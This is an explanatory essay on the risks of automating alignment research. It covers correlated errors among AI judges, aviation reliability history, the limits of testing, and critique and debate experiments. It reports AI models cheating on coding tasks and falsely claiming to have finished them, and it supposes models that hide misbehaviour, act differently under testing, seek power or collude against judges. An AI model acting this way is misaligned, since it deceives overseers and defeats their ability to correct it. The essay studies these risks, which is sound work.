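People might also be unable to follow some arguments at all, and so unable to find the mistakes in them. A solution for aligning superintelligence could use concepts that no human has, or rules of thumb that an AI system learned from more data than anyone could read.

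The remaining reason is that agents with the same weights, data and training are likely to make the same mistakes. Researchers have tested this more directly than the others, though mostly by asking models questions with known answers. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, used ten AI judges, made up of five small models with two sets of instructions each. The judges chose the better of two responses in 1,133 pairs for which a benchmark already said which was better. The average correlation between the errors of two judges was 0.21, where 0 would mean that their errors were unrelated. With *n* judges and an average correlation ρ, the number of independent judges that would give the same amount of information is

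n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ).

For these ten judges, that comes to about 3.5. In one category of questions, Hossain and colleagues repeatedly drew samples of 100 pairs and ran two statistical tests on the votes. The first test treated every vote as independent, and the second allowed for shared errors. In 28% of the samples, only the first test found a significant difference. In mathematics, this happened in at most 2% of samples.

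Better models shared more of their errors. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right 91–93% of the time on a smaller set of pairs, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, which made the three equivalent to about 1.4 independent judges. They all made the same mistake 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have. Two leading models from the same company shared about as many errors as two from different companies. Some of these shared errors could be mistakes in the benchmark, since three good judges will all seem wrong wherever it marks the worse response as better. Adding five weaker models to a panel of six leading ones doubled the amount of independent information, but the majority vote of the three leading models alone was still more accurate, so the added independence didn't make up for the weaker models' poorer judgement.

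*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models (2025)* reports the same pattern in a much larger set of models. The more accurate two models are, the more often they agree when both are wrong. According to *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, while the best single model scored 90.5%. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) gives correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of three companies' models on 568 forecasting questions. These correlations are harder to interpret, because any two forecasters who give an event a 60% chance will make the same error whether or not it happens.

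These experiments show that agreement between models is weaker evidence than it looks. Bowkis and colleagues suspect that AI research has more shared errors than human research, but the experiments don't show this. The disagreements between the two NeurIPS committees suggest that human reviewers' errors are often individual, but nobody has compared human and AI errors on alignment research. *Preparing for Automated Alignment* proposes something close to a direct test of reviewers, in which safety researchers would read AI outputs without knowing which were flawed. Its author now thinks the plan mostly doesn't work in its current form.

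There is better evidence that AI agents make many errors. Bowkis and colleagues cite the developers' own reports that Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on 45% of impossible coding tasks and that GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished such a task 29% of the time. They acknowledge that many of these errors are still fairly easy to catch.

### Errors over several generations

The plan needs a sound assessment for every new agent. If there are ten generations and each assessment has an independent 95% chance of being right, the chance that all ten are right is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. Raising that chance to 95% would require each assessment to be about 99.5% reliable.

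Assuming that the assessments are independent is convenient but unrealistic. If they all rely on the same method, and that method either always works or never does, the chance that all ten are right is 95%. But when the method fails, all ten are wrong, so comparing them cannot reveal the errors. With independent errors, a failure would usually mean one wrong assessment among nine right ones.

A misaligned agent that gets through helps to assess its successor, so the next assessment is probably less than 95% reliable. This makes the first mistake much harder to recover from, though it doesn't change the 60% chance of making no mistake at all. Reliability may also fall as agents become harder to understand, or rise as the methods improve. And an overconfident assessment does no damage if the agent happens to be aligned.

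Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, modelled a similar chain, in which a trusted model oversees a stronger one that then becomes the trusted model for the next step. They estimated how the chance of successful oversight depends on the abilities of both models, and how many steps would make success most likely. They used the Elo scale, on which a player 400 points ahead is expected to score about 91%. For a system 400 points ahead of its first overseer, the chain succeeded 51.7% of the time in a debate game and between 9.4% and 13.5% in three others. The rates were lower for stronger systems. The stronger system is an opponent in these games, so the results are a better guide to scheming than to honest mistakes.

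*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) argues mathematically that such chains cannot escape a basic limit. No general procedure can determine, for every self-modifying overseer, whether its verdicts will still be correct after its next modification, and any overseer added to check it has the same problem. This is a worst-case result. Similarly, no general procedure can determine whether an arbitrary computer program will ever stop, but programmers can often prove that a particular one will.

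### Doubts about the two remedies

Bowkis and colleagues conclude that agents have to learn to do hard-to-supervise tasks well, and that training them on human approval won't achieve this. They consider two alternatives and find gaps in both.

Developers could train an agent on an easier task and hope that what it learns carries over to a harder one. Suppose they want it to design experiments that reveal whether a model is honest. They can't reliably grade such designs, so they train it to predict the results of existing honesty tests, because they can grade those predictions. The agent may learn what makes models honest, or it may only learn what makes them do well on those tests. If the tests don't measure honesty, the training won't teach the agent anything useful about it.

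To find out what the agent has learned, developers would need a theory that predicts how skills carry over, or a way to grade the real task. If they could grade the real task, much of the original problem would be gone. Some people are hopeful because models have become good at writing, which has no exact test of success either. Bowkis and colleagues reply that people are good judges of writing, so human feedback is enough to explain the improvement.

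The alternative is to break a hard judgement into smaller ones. In debate, for example, two AI systems argue about a claim until their disagreement narrows to a single step that a person can check. This suits a deductive argument, in which the conclusion follows if every step is correct. But a safety assessment also needs answers to questions such as how much an experiment on one deliberately flawed model reveals about Agent N+1. Experts may disagree about that, and a wrong answer can undermine everything that relies on the experiment.

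Somebody also has to combine the answers. In the constructed example, a person could judge each of the ten studies correctly, multiply the probabilities and get 0.1% when the right answer was 17%. Bowkis and colleagues say existing oversight methods have no good solution to this. They still think dividing up a task helps if the parts are easier to judge than the whole, but leave open how often that is true in alignment research.

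They suggest having one agent condense a large body of research into a few new studies. A second agent would see only these studies and try to predict the original papers' conclusions, and the more accurate its predictions, the better the condensed version. People would then have fewer papers to check and combine. But if the original conclusions share an error, a good condensed version will contain it too. They also propose testing agents directly on sets of related events, to see whether the agents combine correlated probabilities correctly.

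### Replies

As Bowkis and colleagues say, human research has many of the same faults. This is a good reason not to trust a safety assessment just because people wrote it. But it doesn't make an AI-written assessment any less likely to be wrong, and that likelihood is what matters to a developer, whoever wrote the assessment.

Another reader of Bowkis and colleagues' summary expected people to discount AI research once they knew that some of it was bad. A million AI-written papers might then change their minds only as much as a few thousand human-written ones, and most of the loss would be in productivity. That seems a fair description of how people treat sources they don't trust, but discounting each paper doesn't account for an error that all the papers share. If the assessors in the constructed example decide that a schemer would pass each study 90% of the time, then after ten studies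 they put the probability of scheming at 26%, which is more cautious than the correct 17%. After a hundred studies they put it at 0.003%, although the correct figure is still 17%. Discounting each paper therefore fails when there is a lot of research, which is what automation is meant to produce.

Replication, which Leike suggested, has a similar limit. In the constructed example, all ten results are genuine and would replicate. The assessors need a test of the shared assumption, or a study that doesn't depend on it. One participant in the same discussion had been building an interface that shows which assumptions and datasets several projects share and lets a reviewer rerun any result with one click. The participant hadn't yet found a version useful enough to adopt.

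The best reply is that some alignment work has objective measures. Chen and colleagues cite Bowkis and colleagues and argue that their own tasks are comparatively safe to automate, because benchmarks chosen in advance determine whether a fix works and nobody has to be persuaded by the agent's write-up. They also say that their results may not carry over to open-ended research that is hard to supervise. Within those limits the reply is convincing, because people can trust that the scores are real, though they still have to decide what improved scores imply about a model's behaviour elsewhere.

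Their agents' work also shows that a large amount of AI research can have little variety. Of the methods for flattery, 98% trained the model on its own non-flattering answers, and 95% of those for power seeking used the same general kind of training on preferred and rejected answers. Chen and colleagues attribute this to the dominant literature. The agents also shared a survey of that literature and could see one another's results, so a different set-up might have produced more variety. The convergence did little harm to the search for a method that works, since the scores kept rising. But counting each successful method as separate evidence in a safety assessment would repeat the mistake in the constructed example.

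An engineer who verifies robots and other physical AI systems thought that measurement could go further than Bowkis and colleagues suggest. Engineers in that field list the situations that matter, record how many their tests have covered, and keep looking for ones they left out. This lets them count part of what would otherwise be a vague judgement about whether a system behaves acceptably. The engineer conceded that this method doesn't help with combining correlated evidence, and that the hardest cases would be systems that behave differently because someone is measuring them.

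## What the history of engineering shows, and whether it carries over to AI

Engineers have made many dangerous machines reliable without first proving them safe, and LeCun's objection relies on that record. He made it in a July 2023 post answering OpenAI's four-year plan, and *OpenAI Launches Superalignment Taskforce* quotes the post in full. He wrote that nobody simply "solves" the safety of turbojets, cars, rockets or human societies, and that engineering for reliability is always "a process of continuous & iterative refinement".

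In the post and other remarks from that year, he claims that there is no final solution to alignment, that safety work has to wait until somebody has a credible design, and that machines become reliable because engineers correct the failures that turn up in use.

### What is in dispute

Hardly anyone in the debate defends a final solution. Ajeya Cotra, who studies risks from AI, replied to LeCun that she strongly agreed with him on this. She sees the goal as continuing to avoid catastrophic harm as AI systems become more powerful. Leike told another critic of the plan that his goal was different from solving alignment "once and for all". OpenAI did write about solving the problem in its announcement, so LeCun had a point about the wording. But the plan only required each generation of AI to be good enough to help with the next.

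The claim about waiting for a design is more contentious. LeCun has compared current debates about AI safety to debating airliner safety in 1890. In an exchange quoted in *Transcript and brief response to Twitter conversation*, he wrote that until somebody has a "semi credible design", people are "discussing the sex of angels".

He doesn't follow this rule himself. He told TIME that he had thought for years about how to make such systems safe, and proposed building objectives into them so that they cannot produce an output that breaks their guardrails. In a later talk in Paris, excerpted in Language Log's *AMI not AGI?*, he complained that developers make language models safe only by fine-tuning, meaning extra training at the end. He called for AI that is "controllable and safe by design", which requires thinking about safety while choosing the design.

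His view makes more sense as a claim that safety work on the wrong kind of AI is wasted, since he thinks language models won't lead to human-level intelligence. In *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (Windows on Theory, 2025), the Harvard computer scientist Boaz Barak instead expects future systems to be largely scaled-up versions of current ones, so he thinks researchers can develop and test safety methods now. He also doubts that a method that shows no sign of working on today's models will work later. The history of engineering can't settle which of them is right about the design of future AI, but it is more informative about correction.

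### How airliners became safe

Barak says that modern commercial aviation has about one fatal accident in 16 million flights, and that deaths per passenger-kilometre took 50 years to fall roughly a hundredfold. Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra (2024), in *Airline safety: Still getting better?*, measured the risk of death per boarding and found that it had roughly halved every decade.

| Period | Passenger boardings for each death |
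|---|---|
| 1968–1977 | 350,000 |
| 1978–1987 | 750,000 |
| 1988–1997 | 1.3 million |
| 1998–2007 | 2.7 million |
| 2008–2017 | 7.9 million |
| 2018–2022 | 13.7 million |

These figures fit LeCun's account well. Flying kept getting safer for half a century after engineers had a working design and a good theory of flight, and no single discovery explains the improvement. Thousands of passengers died along the way, as TIME's editors pointed out in a note when LeCun described the decades of fine-tuning to the magazine.

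But engineers also test and analyze an aircraft before anyone boards. To certify a jet engine, the maker runs it through at least 150 hours of demanding tests, fires birds into it, and breaks off a fan blade at full speed to show that the casing will hold the pieces. An airliner's designers list the ways its systems could fail and must show that any failure that would destroy the aircraft is "extremely improbable", which regulators take to mean no more than about once in a billion flight hours.

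Regulators got that number from accident records, which showed about one serious accident per million flight hours. Failures in the aircraft's own systems had caused about a tenth of these, so regulators allowed a new design one serious accident from system failures per ten million flight hours. They assumed that about a hundred different system failures could cause such an accident, and divided the allowance equally among them.

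The de Havilland Comet, the first jet airliner, shows that correcting a design can take more than seeing it fail. One broke up in the air in January 1954. Engineers made dozens of changes to address suspected causes, and the Comet went back into service. About two weeks later, a second one broke up. Investigators then put a Comet's fuselage in a water tank and repeatedly pressurized the cabin until the metal gave way, after the equivalent of about 3,000 flights. De Havilland's own test section had lasted more than 16,000 cycles, but its engineers had first loaded that section well beyond normal pressure, which inadvertently strengthened the metal where cracks start.

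So the maker's test was misleading, and so was the first round of corrections. The investigators succeeded because they had wreckage and a spare aircraft to destroy, and knew enough physics to understand what they saw. Designers of later airliners tested for fatigue much more thoroughly. Since lessons from one accident become requirements for the next design, we can't tell from the falling death rate how much of the improvement came from work done before aircraft entered service and how much came from accidents.

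### What failure-free testing can show

Testing alone could never have established a rate of one failure in a billion hours. If a machine fails at a constant rate of λ per hour, the probability that it runs for *n* hours without failing is e^(−λn), which is about 5% when λ is 3/*n*. Testers who have run a machine for *n* hours without a failure can therefore say with 95% confidence that its failure rate is no higher than about 3/*n*.

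To support a rate of one failure per billion hours, testers would need three billion hours without a failure, which is about 340,000 years on one machine or 340 years on a thousand. If one failure occurs during the test, they would need about 4.7 billion hours.

Ricky Butler and George Finelli (1993) drew the consequence for computers that control aircraft in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini (1993) reached a similar conclusion from another direction, in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*. Suppose assessors start with no opinion about a program's failure rate, and it runs for *n* hours without failing. The probability that it will run for another *m* hours without failing is then about

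n / (n + m).

After 1,000 hours without a failure, the program has a 50% chance of running another 1,000 hours without one and a 10% chance of running another 9,000. If assessors believe after a feasible test that the failure rate is one per billion hours, they must have had strong reasons to believe it beforehand.

Aircraft engineers partly avoid this problem by testing the parts and calculating the reliability of the whole. In the 1980s, US regulators began to let twin-engine airliners fly up to two hours from the nearest suitable airport. They wanted engines to shut down in flight no more than about once in 20,000 engine hours, a rate that airlines can observe. An aircraft with two such engines loses one about once in 10,000 flight hours. The chance that the other stops during the two hours to the airport is also about one in 10,000. Multiplying the two gives one double failure in 100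 million flight hours. Showing that directly would take 300 million failure-free hours.

Multiplying the engines' failure probabilities is valid only if the engines fail independently. In 1983, mechanics left the same oil seals off all three engines of an Eastern Air Lines jet. All three stopped in flight, and the crew restarted one in time to land. Butler and Finelli raise the same problem for safety systems in which several separately written programs vote. To show that the programs hardly ever fail together, engineers would have to test the combination for as long as a single program with the same reliability.

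AI is easier to test in one respect, because a developer with enough chips could run a million copies of a model at once and collect three billion hours in about four months. But those hours are useful evidence only if the test situations resemble the ones the model will meet in use, and if it behaves the same way in both. Suppose a model would misuse its access only when it had a real chance of getting away with it. Three billion hours of testing would not reveal this if the tests never offered such a chance, or if the model could tell that they were tests.

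### A specification and a known environment

When engineers can't test a device for long enough, they rely on understanding it. *Are there lessons from high-reliability engineering for AGI safety?* describes how they do this and asks whether it could be done for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work people do. The post responds to Joshua Achiam, whom it introduces as OpenAI's head of mission alignment. In 2021 Achiam wrote that AI developers would "get there" if they adopted the safety practices of other engineering professions, and that rejecting those practices wholesale was a very dumb mistake. In 2022 he called for a specification hundreds of pages long, giving the required behaviour and error tolerances for each kind of use.

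The post's author had worked as a physicist at an engineering firm where colleagues built missile guidance systems and an instrument for the Parker Solar Probe, a spacecraft that flies through the sun's outer atmosphere. Those engineers knew exactly what each device had to do and in what conditions. They built models that predicted the performance of the whole device from the tolerances of its components. They collected large amounts of data from their tests, as well as a pass or fail result, because any mismatch with the prediction could reveal something the model had left out. They couldn't test the instrument in the sun's atmosphere beforehand, but it worked the first time.

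That is a counterexample to the strongest reading of LeCun's claim. Some machines work on first use because their makers understand them well enough to predict what they will do. But the example doesn't help OpenAI's plan much, because nobody understands a large AI model that well.

Developers also have trouble specifying what an AI system should do. A sensor's specification can require it to report a quantity every so many milliseconds with no more than a certain amount of noise. The post asks what the equivalent would be for an AI system that founds and runs a company as Jeff Bezos did with Amazon. In 1994 nobody could have written instructions for running a modern cloud computing business, because nobody had invented one. An automated alignment researcher is hard to specify for the same reason, since its developers want it to find methods they haven't thought of.

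Developers could instead specify what the system must not do. LeCun told TIME that designing guardrails is easier than people think because it is "somewhat similar to designing laws for people". The post argues that a clever AI system that follows only the letter of a list of prohibitions will find loopholes, however long the list is. It adds that if the system follows the spirit, the list might as well say "Don't do bad things", and nobody knows how to guarantee obedience to that either.

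This conclusion is a bit hasty. A long specification can settle cases about which reasonable people disagree, such as how much medical advice a chatbot should give. One commenter on the post pointed out that AI labs already write long specifications for such cases and add to them as models improve. Another recommended the methods of Nancy Leveson, an expert on industrial accidents. Engineers using these methods specify unacceptable outcomes and the conditions in which outside events could cause them. If lightning must never strike a device, for example, they design it so that it is never outdoors in a thunderstorm.

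Barak also wants detailed specifications. He writes in Windows on Theory that AI should follow them exactly where they are clear, and elsewhere follow the reading that a jury of ordinary people would find reasonable. He admits that nobody yet knows how to make a model comply to any required level of reliability, or how to find contradictions in a specification automatically. So developers can write a useful specification for at least part of what an AI system does, but they lack a way to show that the system will follow it in situations they haven't tested.

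Another exchange under the post concerns situations of that kind. A reader suggested aiming for high reliability on narrow tasks, such as making a single model response resist certain attacks 99.99% of the time, and argued that car makers improve vehicles without solving every problem that traffic causes. The author answered that a car might be 99.99% reliable at under 10 km/h on a warm, dry indoor track and still fail at speed in cold rain, and that engineers need to understand the car to predict how it will do in the rain. The author expects a similar gap between the conditions in which people can safely test advanced AI and those in which companies will want to use it.

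### Failures that people can see

An air crash is easy to notice, but Bowkis and colleagues argue that mistaken alignment research may look just like good research. LeCun expects customers and regulators to press developers hard to get rid of unaligned systems. They probably will when a system gives obviously bad answers, but they can't object to errors they don't notice.

Barak argues that for truly dangerous uses, detecting misuse is more important than preventing it. He quotes a former colleague, Butler Lampson, who used to say that alarms, not locks, keep burglars out of houses. If a model merely refuses dangerous requests, an attacker can keep trying until one attempt succeeds, but if someone is watching, the attacker has to escape notice every time. Even if monitors catch only 5% of attempts, the chance that 50 independent attempts all go unnoticed is about 8%.

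Correcting an AI model can also make its remaining faults harder to detect. Replacing cracked metal parts doesn't make later cracks harder to find, but if developers keep changing a model until their tools find nothing wrong, they may end up with a model whose faults the tools can't find. *OpenAI Launches Superalignment Taskforce* raised this objection to OpenAI's plan, and Leike replied in a comment that the risk depends on how much developers learn from each check. If they submit one model a week and hear only whether it passed, they learn at most one bit of information a week. He pointed out that ImageNet was still a useful test after researchers had spent many years choosing image-recognition models by their scores on it.

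His reply supports using such tools sparingly, but even a little information can do harm. Suppose every version of a model is flawed and one in ten has a flaw the tool misses. A laboratory that discards each version that fails will need ten attempts, on average, to find a flawed version that passes.

### Whether there would be a second attempt

After every air crash, engineers could still investigate, and regulators could still ground the fleet. If an AI system could stop people from switching it off or changing it, its first serious failure might leave them unable to correct it. *Are there lessons from high-reliability engineering for AGI safety?* compares this situation to the solar probe. People can safely run some tests on advanced AI in advance, but the first time many such systems have an opportunity to take power permanently, they have to behave well, "with no do-overs".

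LeCun doubts that AI systems would want power. He told TIME that the desire to dominate comes from evolution in hierarchical social species, and that orangutans are intelligent without having it. That is a good reply to the claim that intelligence by itself produces ambition, but critics worry instead that a system may seek power because power helps with whatever else it is trying to do. *OpenAI Launches Superalignment Taskforce* predicts that a capable system would do this. LeCun would prevent it by building in guardrails, but they would have to work the first time.

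He has also said that, at worst, people won't find a way to make these systems safe and so won't deploy them. One commenter on the *Transcript and brief response to Twitter conversation* thought this was the real disagreement between the two sides, who differ on how much warning people will get and whether companies such as Meta would reliably stop. Aviation gives some reason for doubt. After a Boeing 737 MAX crashed in October 2018, regulators let the type keep flying while Boeing worked on a fix, and grounded it only after a second crash in March 2019. The two crashes killed 346 people, even though the industry had strict regulators and long experience of investigating accidents.

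#### Growing gradually

If AI improves in small steps, people may meet the serious problems first in systems that are too weak to do much damage. Connor Leahy, a critic of OpenAI's plan, argued that people must solve alignment before building human-level AI, because otherwise they won't control it. Leike answered that alignment isn't all or nothing, and that his smaller target, a roughly human-level system, is much easier to reach. Leahy called this a sensible point and asked how OpenAI would make sure the system was human-level "and no more".

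Leike answered, in a comment on *OpenAI Launches Superalignment Taskforce*, that language models had been moving fairly slowly through the range of human ability. GPT-4, for example, was better than some people and worse than others at many tasks. He therefore expected a period in which models would be very useful for alignment research, if they were aligned well enough.

According to the same commentary, small steps were unlikely to help because errors could build up from one generation to the next, as in a game of telephone. Leike replied that people wouldn't have to pass alignment down such a chain. If a model suggests a better training method, they can use it to train the next model themselves, taking only the idea from the first. He compared this to building the first compiler, a program that translates other programs into machine code. Programmers wrote a minimal one by hand and used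 it to build a better one.

Programmers can check a compiler by running the programs it produces, but nobody has such a direct test for a training method meant to improve alignment.

#### Testing weaker systems

Leike told Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing critic of such plans, that the alignment of GPT-5 would help to show whether OpenAI was making progress. *OpenAI Launches Superalignment Taskforce* called it fatal to judge progress on superintelligence by such models, because a method might work only while a model is clever enough to follow it but not clever enough to get round it, and another might fail now but work later. Leike answered that he was trying to align a human-level researcher, and that methods for doing so have to start working on some less capable model. This is a fair defence of testing on GPT-5, but it doesn't establish how far the results would apply to more capable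 models.

*Are there lessons from high-reliability engineering for AGI safety?* uses an analogy to reject gradual testing. Someone who fears that a nuclear bomb might ignite the atmosphere gains nothing by first testing one a tenth as powerful, then one a fifth as powerful, and so on. Manhattan Project physicists did worry about this, and relied on calculations of how the atmosphere would lose heat. This is another case in which people had to establish safety in advance, and they could because they had a theory.

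The analogy fits AI if the dangerous behaviour appears without earlier signs. It fits less well if weaker systems make clumsy attempts at the same behaviour, because developers can study and correct those attempts. But a system that has learned to hide its attempts would look much like one that has stopped making them. Early attempts are therefore most useful when developers can explain why the attempts disappeared.

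#### Layers of defence

Developers can also combine several imperfect safeguards, so that an error has to get past all of them. One reader of the post on high-reliability engineering argued that a laboratory would run a data centre full of superintelligences rather than just one, and that if 99.9% were aligned, they could watch the rest. The reader compared this to building reliable institutions out of unreliable people.

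For this to work, the copies have to fail separately. If three safeguards each independently miss one attack in a hundred, only one attack in a million gets through. But if one attack in a thousand exploits a weakness that all three share, at least one in a thousand gets through. Copies of one model may well share such a weakness, as the three engines with the missing seals did.

Barak trusts such defences more than most do. He argues in Windows on Theory that humanity can survive an unaligned superintelligence, and points to Kim Jong Un, whom he considers one of the most misaligned people who ever lived and who has an estimated 50 or more nuclear bombs. The comparison is reassuring only while the rest of the world is stronger than the misaligned system. Other states can deter North Korea because it could not overpower them.

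Developers have some influence over whether they get a second attempt. They can make each new model only slightly more capable than the last, limit what it can reach, and wait until they understand a failure before going on. But companies racing one another will find it hard to wait. According to Transformer, many people working with AI in the 2010s thought alignment might have to be solved on the first try, and some researchers now think most of the work is done. *How hard a problem is alignment?* roughly estimates instead that the field is 10–20% of the way to solving alignment and is unlikely to finish in time at its present rate. Comparing person-years of effort, it suggests that making AI safe is harder than making steam engines safe was, but probably easier than the Apollo programme.

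### AI help without a handover

Barak agrees with LeCun that safety takes continuing work, but he doesn't expect ordinary correction to be fast enough. He writes in Windows on Theory that aviation had 50 years, while AI may go from the equivalent of bicycles to spaceships in ten. An airline can count safe landings, but no single measure covers all the ways a general-purpose system can go wrong. Markets and institutions also adapt more slowly than the technology, so he doesn't think demand for safe products will solve the problem by itself.

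He wants AI systems to do a growing share of safety research, but he rejects one plan for using them, in which a laboratory first builds an expert AI researcher, then has it solve alignment, and only then deploys AGI. He argues that by the time such a researcher exists, companies will already be using powerful AI agents where they could do great harm. AI abilities are uneven, many companies in many countries are competing, and people may recognise AGI only after it has arrived, as they do with recessions. He therefore expects no pause between having the researcher and needing its results.

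He also doubts that the researcher would find one brilliant idea that solves the problem. He expects safety to resemble computer security, which depends on many layers of protection and a lot of infrastructure. An AI system that excels at finding software flaws doesn't help much unless companies already have a secure way to send out fixes. People can also be slow to act on what they know. Researchers knew in 1996 that MD5, a method for checking that nobody has altered a file, had weaknesses. Practical attacks followed in 2004, but many systems were still using it in 2020.

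An AI that does alignment research would itself need protection from attacks. It would read web pages, use other people's data and install their software, and an attacker could tamper with any of these. Developers need at least a partial defense before they can rely on the AI's work, so they can't leave the problem entirely to the AI.

Barak's objection applies less to Leike's version of the plan than it seems to, because Leike needs only a period in which models are useful for alignment research and aligned well enough to use, not a clean gap between two stages. But if that period overlaps with wide deployment, a company will want the same models and chips for its products. Barak therefore proposes that developers start now to devote a fixed and sufficiently high share of their computing power to safety research, monitoring and repairs, and always keep doing so. The tools for detecting failures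 and correcting deployed systems would then exist before AI researchers suggest better ways to use them.

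## Experiments in which AI helps people judge difficult work

People can only correct faults that somebody notices, and Leike's plan relies on AI to help them notice faults in work they couldn't judge alone. Researchers have tested this kind of help by giving people or weaker models questions whose answers the experimenters know, then comparing how often these judges are right with and without it. Help often makes judges more accurate, mostly where they can check a claim against evidence such as a quotation or a test case.

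### Critique, debate and decomposition

In critique, a model reads a piece of work and describes apparent flaws in it, usually quoting the relevant passage. A person checks each criticism against the passage, then judges the whole work. This helps if the model finds flaws the person would have missed and explains them clearly enough for the person to confirm them, and if the person can recognise false alarms.

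An AI critic can help a reviewer find more bugs and still increase the reviewer's total mistakes, if the reviewer believes too many of its false alarms. Suppose 20 of 100 programs have a bug. A reviewer working alone finds 8 of the bugs and rejects no sound programs, so the only mistakes are the 12 missed bugs. With the critic's help, the reviewer finds 14 bugs, but the critic also falsely reports bugs in 40 of the 80 sound programs. If the reviewer believes a tenth of these false reports, the total falls to 10 mistakes. If the reviewer believes half of them, it rises to 26. A laboratory that mainly fears accepting bad work might still prefer 26 mistakes with the critic to 12 without it, because the reviewer misses only 6 bugs instead of 12.

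In debate, two AI debaters, usually copies of one model, argue for different answers. They write opening arguments, read each other's and reply for a fixed number of rounds. A judge who knows less than they do reads the transcript and picks an answer. Debate helps only if a true answer is easier to defend than a false one and the judge recognises the decisive point when a debater makes it. The debaters must also really oppose each other, but Engels and colleagues note that advanced agents might work together to deceive the judge.

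Decomposition splits a question into parts that a person can check. In an example from Leike's 2023 talk, a person can't tell whether a large program is sound, so an assistant looks for bugs. The assistant has to write a complicated test case to prove that a bug is real, so another assistant checks the test case. The splitting continues until a person can judge what is left. No part may depend on a check that itself depends on that part, or the reasoning would be circular.

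Splitting difficult work into parts helps people judge it if the parts are easier to judge than the whole, the parts together cover everything important, and somebody combines the verdicts correctly, which is hard when the verdicts share errors. The person also has to be right about nearly every part. Someone who judges each of 20 parts with 99% accuracy gets all of them right only about 82% of the time, if the mistakes are independent. In the strict form of debate that Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, the judge has to settle only one part of the argument, which saves a lot of work but relies on the opposing debater to pick the part that is wrong.

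### Critics of summaries and code

*Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022) reports an early experiment on critique at OpenAI. The researchers trained one model both to summarise some aspect of a text and to criticise such summaries, so the critic and the summariser had the same training. Reviewers then looked for flaws in summaries written by the model, by people doing their best, and by people who had deliberately hidden a flaw. Some reviewers worked without critiques, and others saw eight from the model.

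Reviewers working alone criticised 54% of the model's summaries, and those with help criticised 78%. Assisted reviewers may have just accepted whatever criticisms the model produced, so the misleading summaries were a better test, because their writers had recorded the flaws they planted. Reviewers found the planted flaw 27% of the time alone and 45% of the time with help. The writers judged about the same share of criticisms valid in both groups, 73% for reviewers working alone and 71% for those with help. But assisted reviewers made more criticisms, so the number of invalid ones also rose, from about 0.23 to 0.39 per summary by these figures.

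The critic's help made a real difference, but reviewers still missed more than half of the planted flaws. Saunders and colleagues also told them to read only as much of the text as they needed, so the critic may have helped partly by reducing how much they had to read.

A less encouraging result comes from Saunders and colleagues, who compared how well a model could tell that an answer was flawed with how well it could explain the flaw. They found no clear sign that the gap between the two narrowed as models grew. Larger models may therefore have relevant knowledge that never appears in their critiques, so human judges can't use it.

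In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues applied the method to code that ChatGPT had written for users. They paid programmers to insert subtle bugs and describe each one as if they had caught it in a review. The programmers also had to check that an AI critic missed the bug at least once in three tries. Training then rewarded a GPT-4 model for critiques that people rated highly. For comparison, other programmers from the same pool, with a median of five years' experience in Python, reviewed the code and spent about 50 minutes on each example.

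The trained critic and ordinary ChatGPT both caught substantially more of the inserted bugs than the programmers did. On code with naturally occurring errors, raters who didn't know who had written each critique preferred the trained critic's to the programmers' 63% of the time. But the AI critics also invented more bugs and raised more trivial complaints. The versions that invented the most bugs also tended to catch the most real ones, since a longer list of complaints is more likely to include the right one. Programmers who edited the AI's critique caught about as many problems as the AI alone and reported fewer false ones.

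McAleese and colleagues also ran the critic on ChatGPT training data that a reviewer had rated "flawless", most of which was not code. When the critic claimed to find a problem, a person who read the critique agreed 24% of the time that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. Second reviewers without critiques rated "flawless" answers that poorly only 6% of the time. Part of this difference arises because the 24% covers only answers the critic had flagged.

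Most of the code samples in these tests were quite short. McAleese and colleagues didn't test bugs spread across a large program, or train a new model on the improved reviews to see whether it wrote better code. They warned that critics could remove some human biases and introduce new, consistent ones. They also regarded critique as only the first level of Leike's scheme and didn't know whether it would work at further levels.

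### Debate about a story the judge can't read

In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Khan, Hughes and colleagues gave two AI debaters a science-fiction story and a question about it with two possible answers. The judge saw the question and the debate but not the story. A tool marked quotations that appeared in the story, and the judge knew to trust only those.

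The researchers compared debate with three other conditions. In the first, the judge had only the question and the two answers. In the second, called consultancy, the judge questioned a single AI adviser who argued for one answer, which was wrong half the time. In the third, the judge could read the whole story, which shows roughly how well anyone could do.

| What the judge had | Model judges' accuracy | Human judges' accuracy |
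|---|---|---|
| Question and answers only | 48% | 60% |
| One AI adviser | 54% | 78% |
| Two AI debaters | 76% | 88% |
| The whole story | 92.5% | about 89%, from an earlier study |

Khan and colleagues also made the models more persuasive, for instance by generating 16 arguments and having another model choose the most convincing. This made judges less accurate when they heard from a single adviser, because it helped advisers arguing for the wrong answer more than those arguing for the right one. When two models debated, it helped the side with the right answer more, so judges became more accurate. This is probably the paper's most important result for alignment, since developers who train a model on a judge's approval are training it to persuade.

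Human judges also had a fair idea of when they were right. They were at least 75% confident in their debate verdicts on 65% of the questions, and 94% of those verdicts were correct.

The results depended heavily on verified quotations. Khan and colleagues acknowledge that without them, a debater with the wrong answer could make up a story in which that answer is correct.

### What it shows to hide the answer

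Studies of scalable oversight have usually relied on questions whose answers are known to the experimenter or to experts but withheld from the judge. Researchers call this design "sandwiching" because the AI system sits between judges who know less than it does and experts who know enough to grade the result. Researchers can use it to measure whether a method gets true information to someone who lacks it, without waiting for a superhuman system.

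Khan and colleagues' results are harder to apply to tasks that nobody can check. Their judges lacked the story but could understand a relevant passage when a debater quoted it. A person judging a much more capable AI system may have every relevant document and still be unable to follow the argument. The questions were also unusually clear, because Khan and colleagues kept only those that every reader with unlimited time had answered correctly and called unambiguous. Leike said in his talk that sandwiching works only where there are experts you can trust, so it doesn't cover tasks on which experts make the same mistake.

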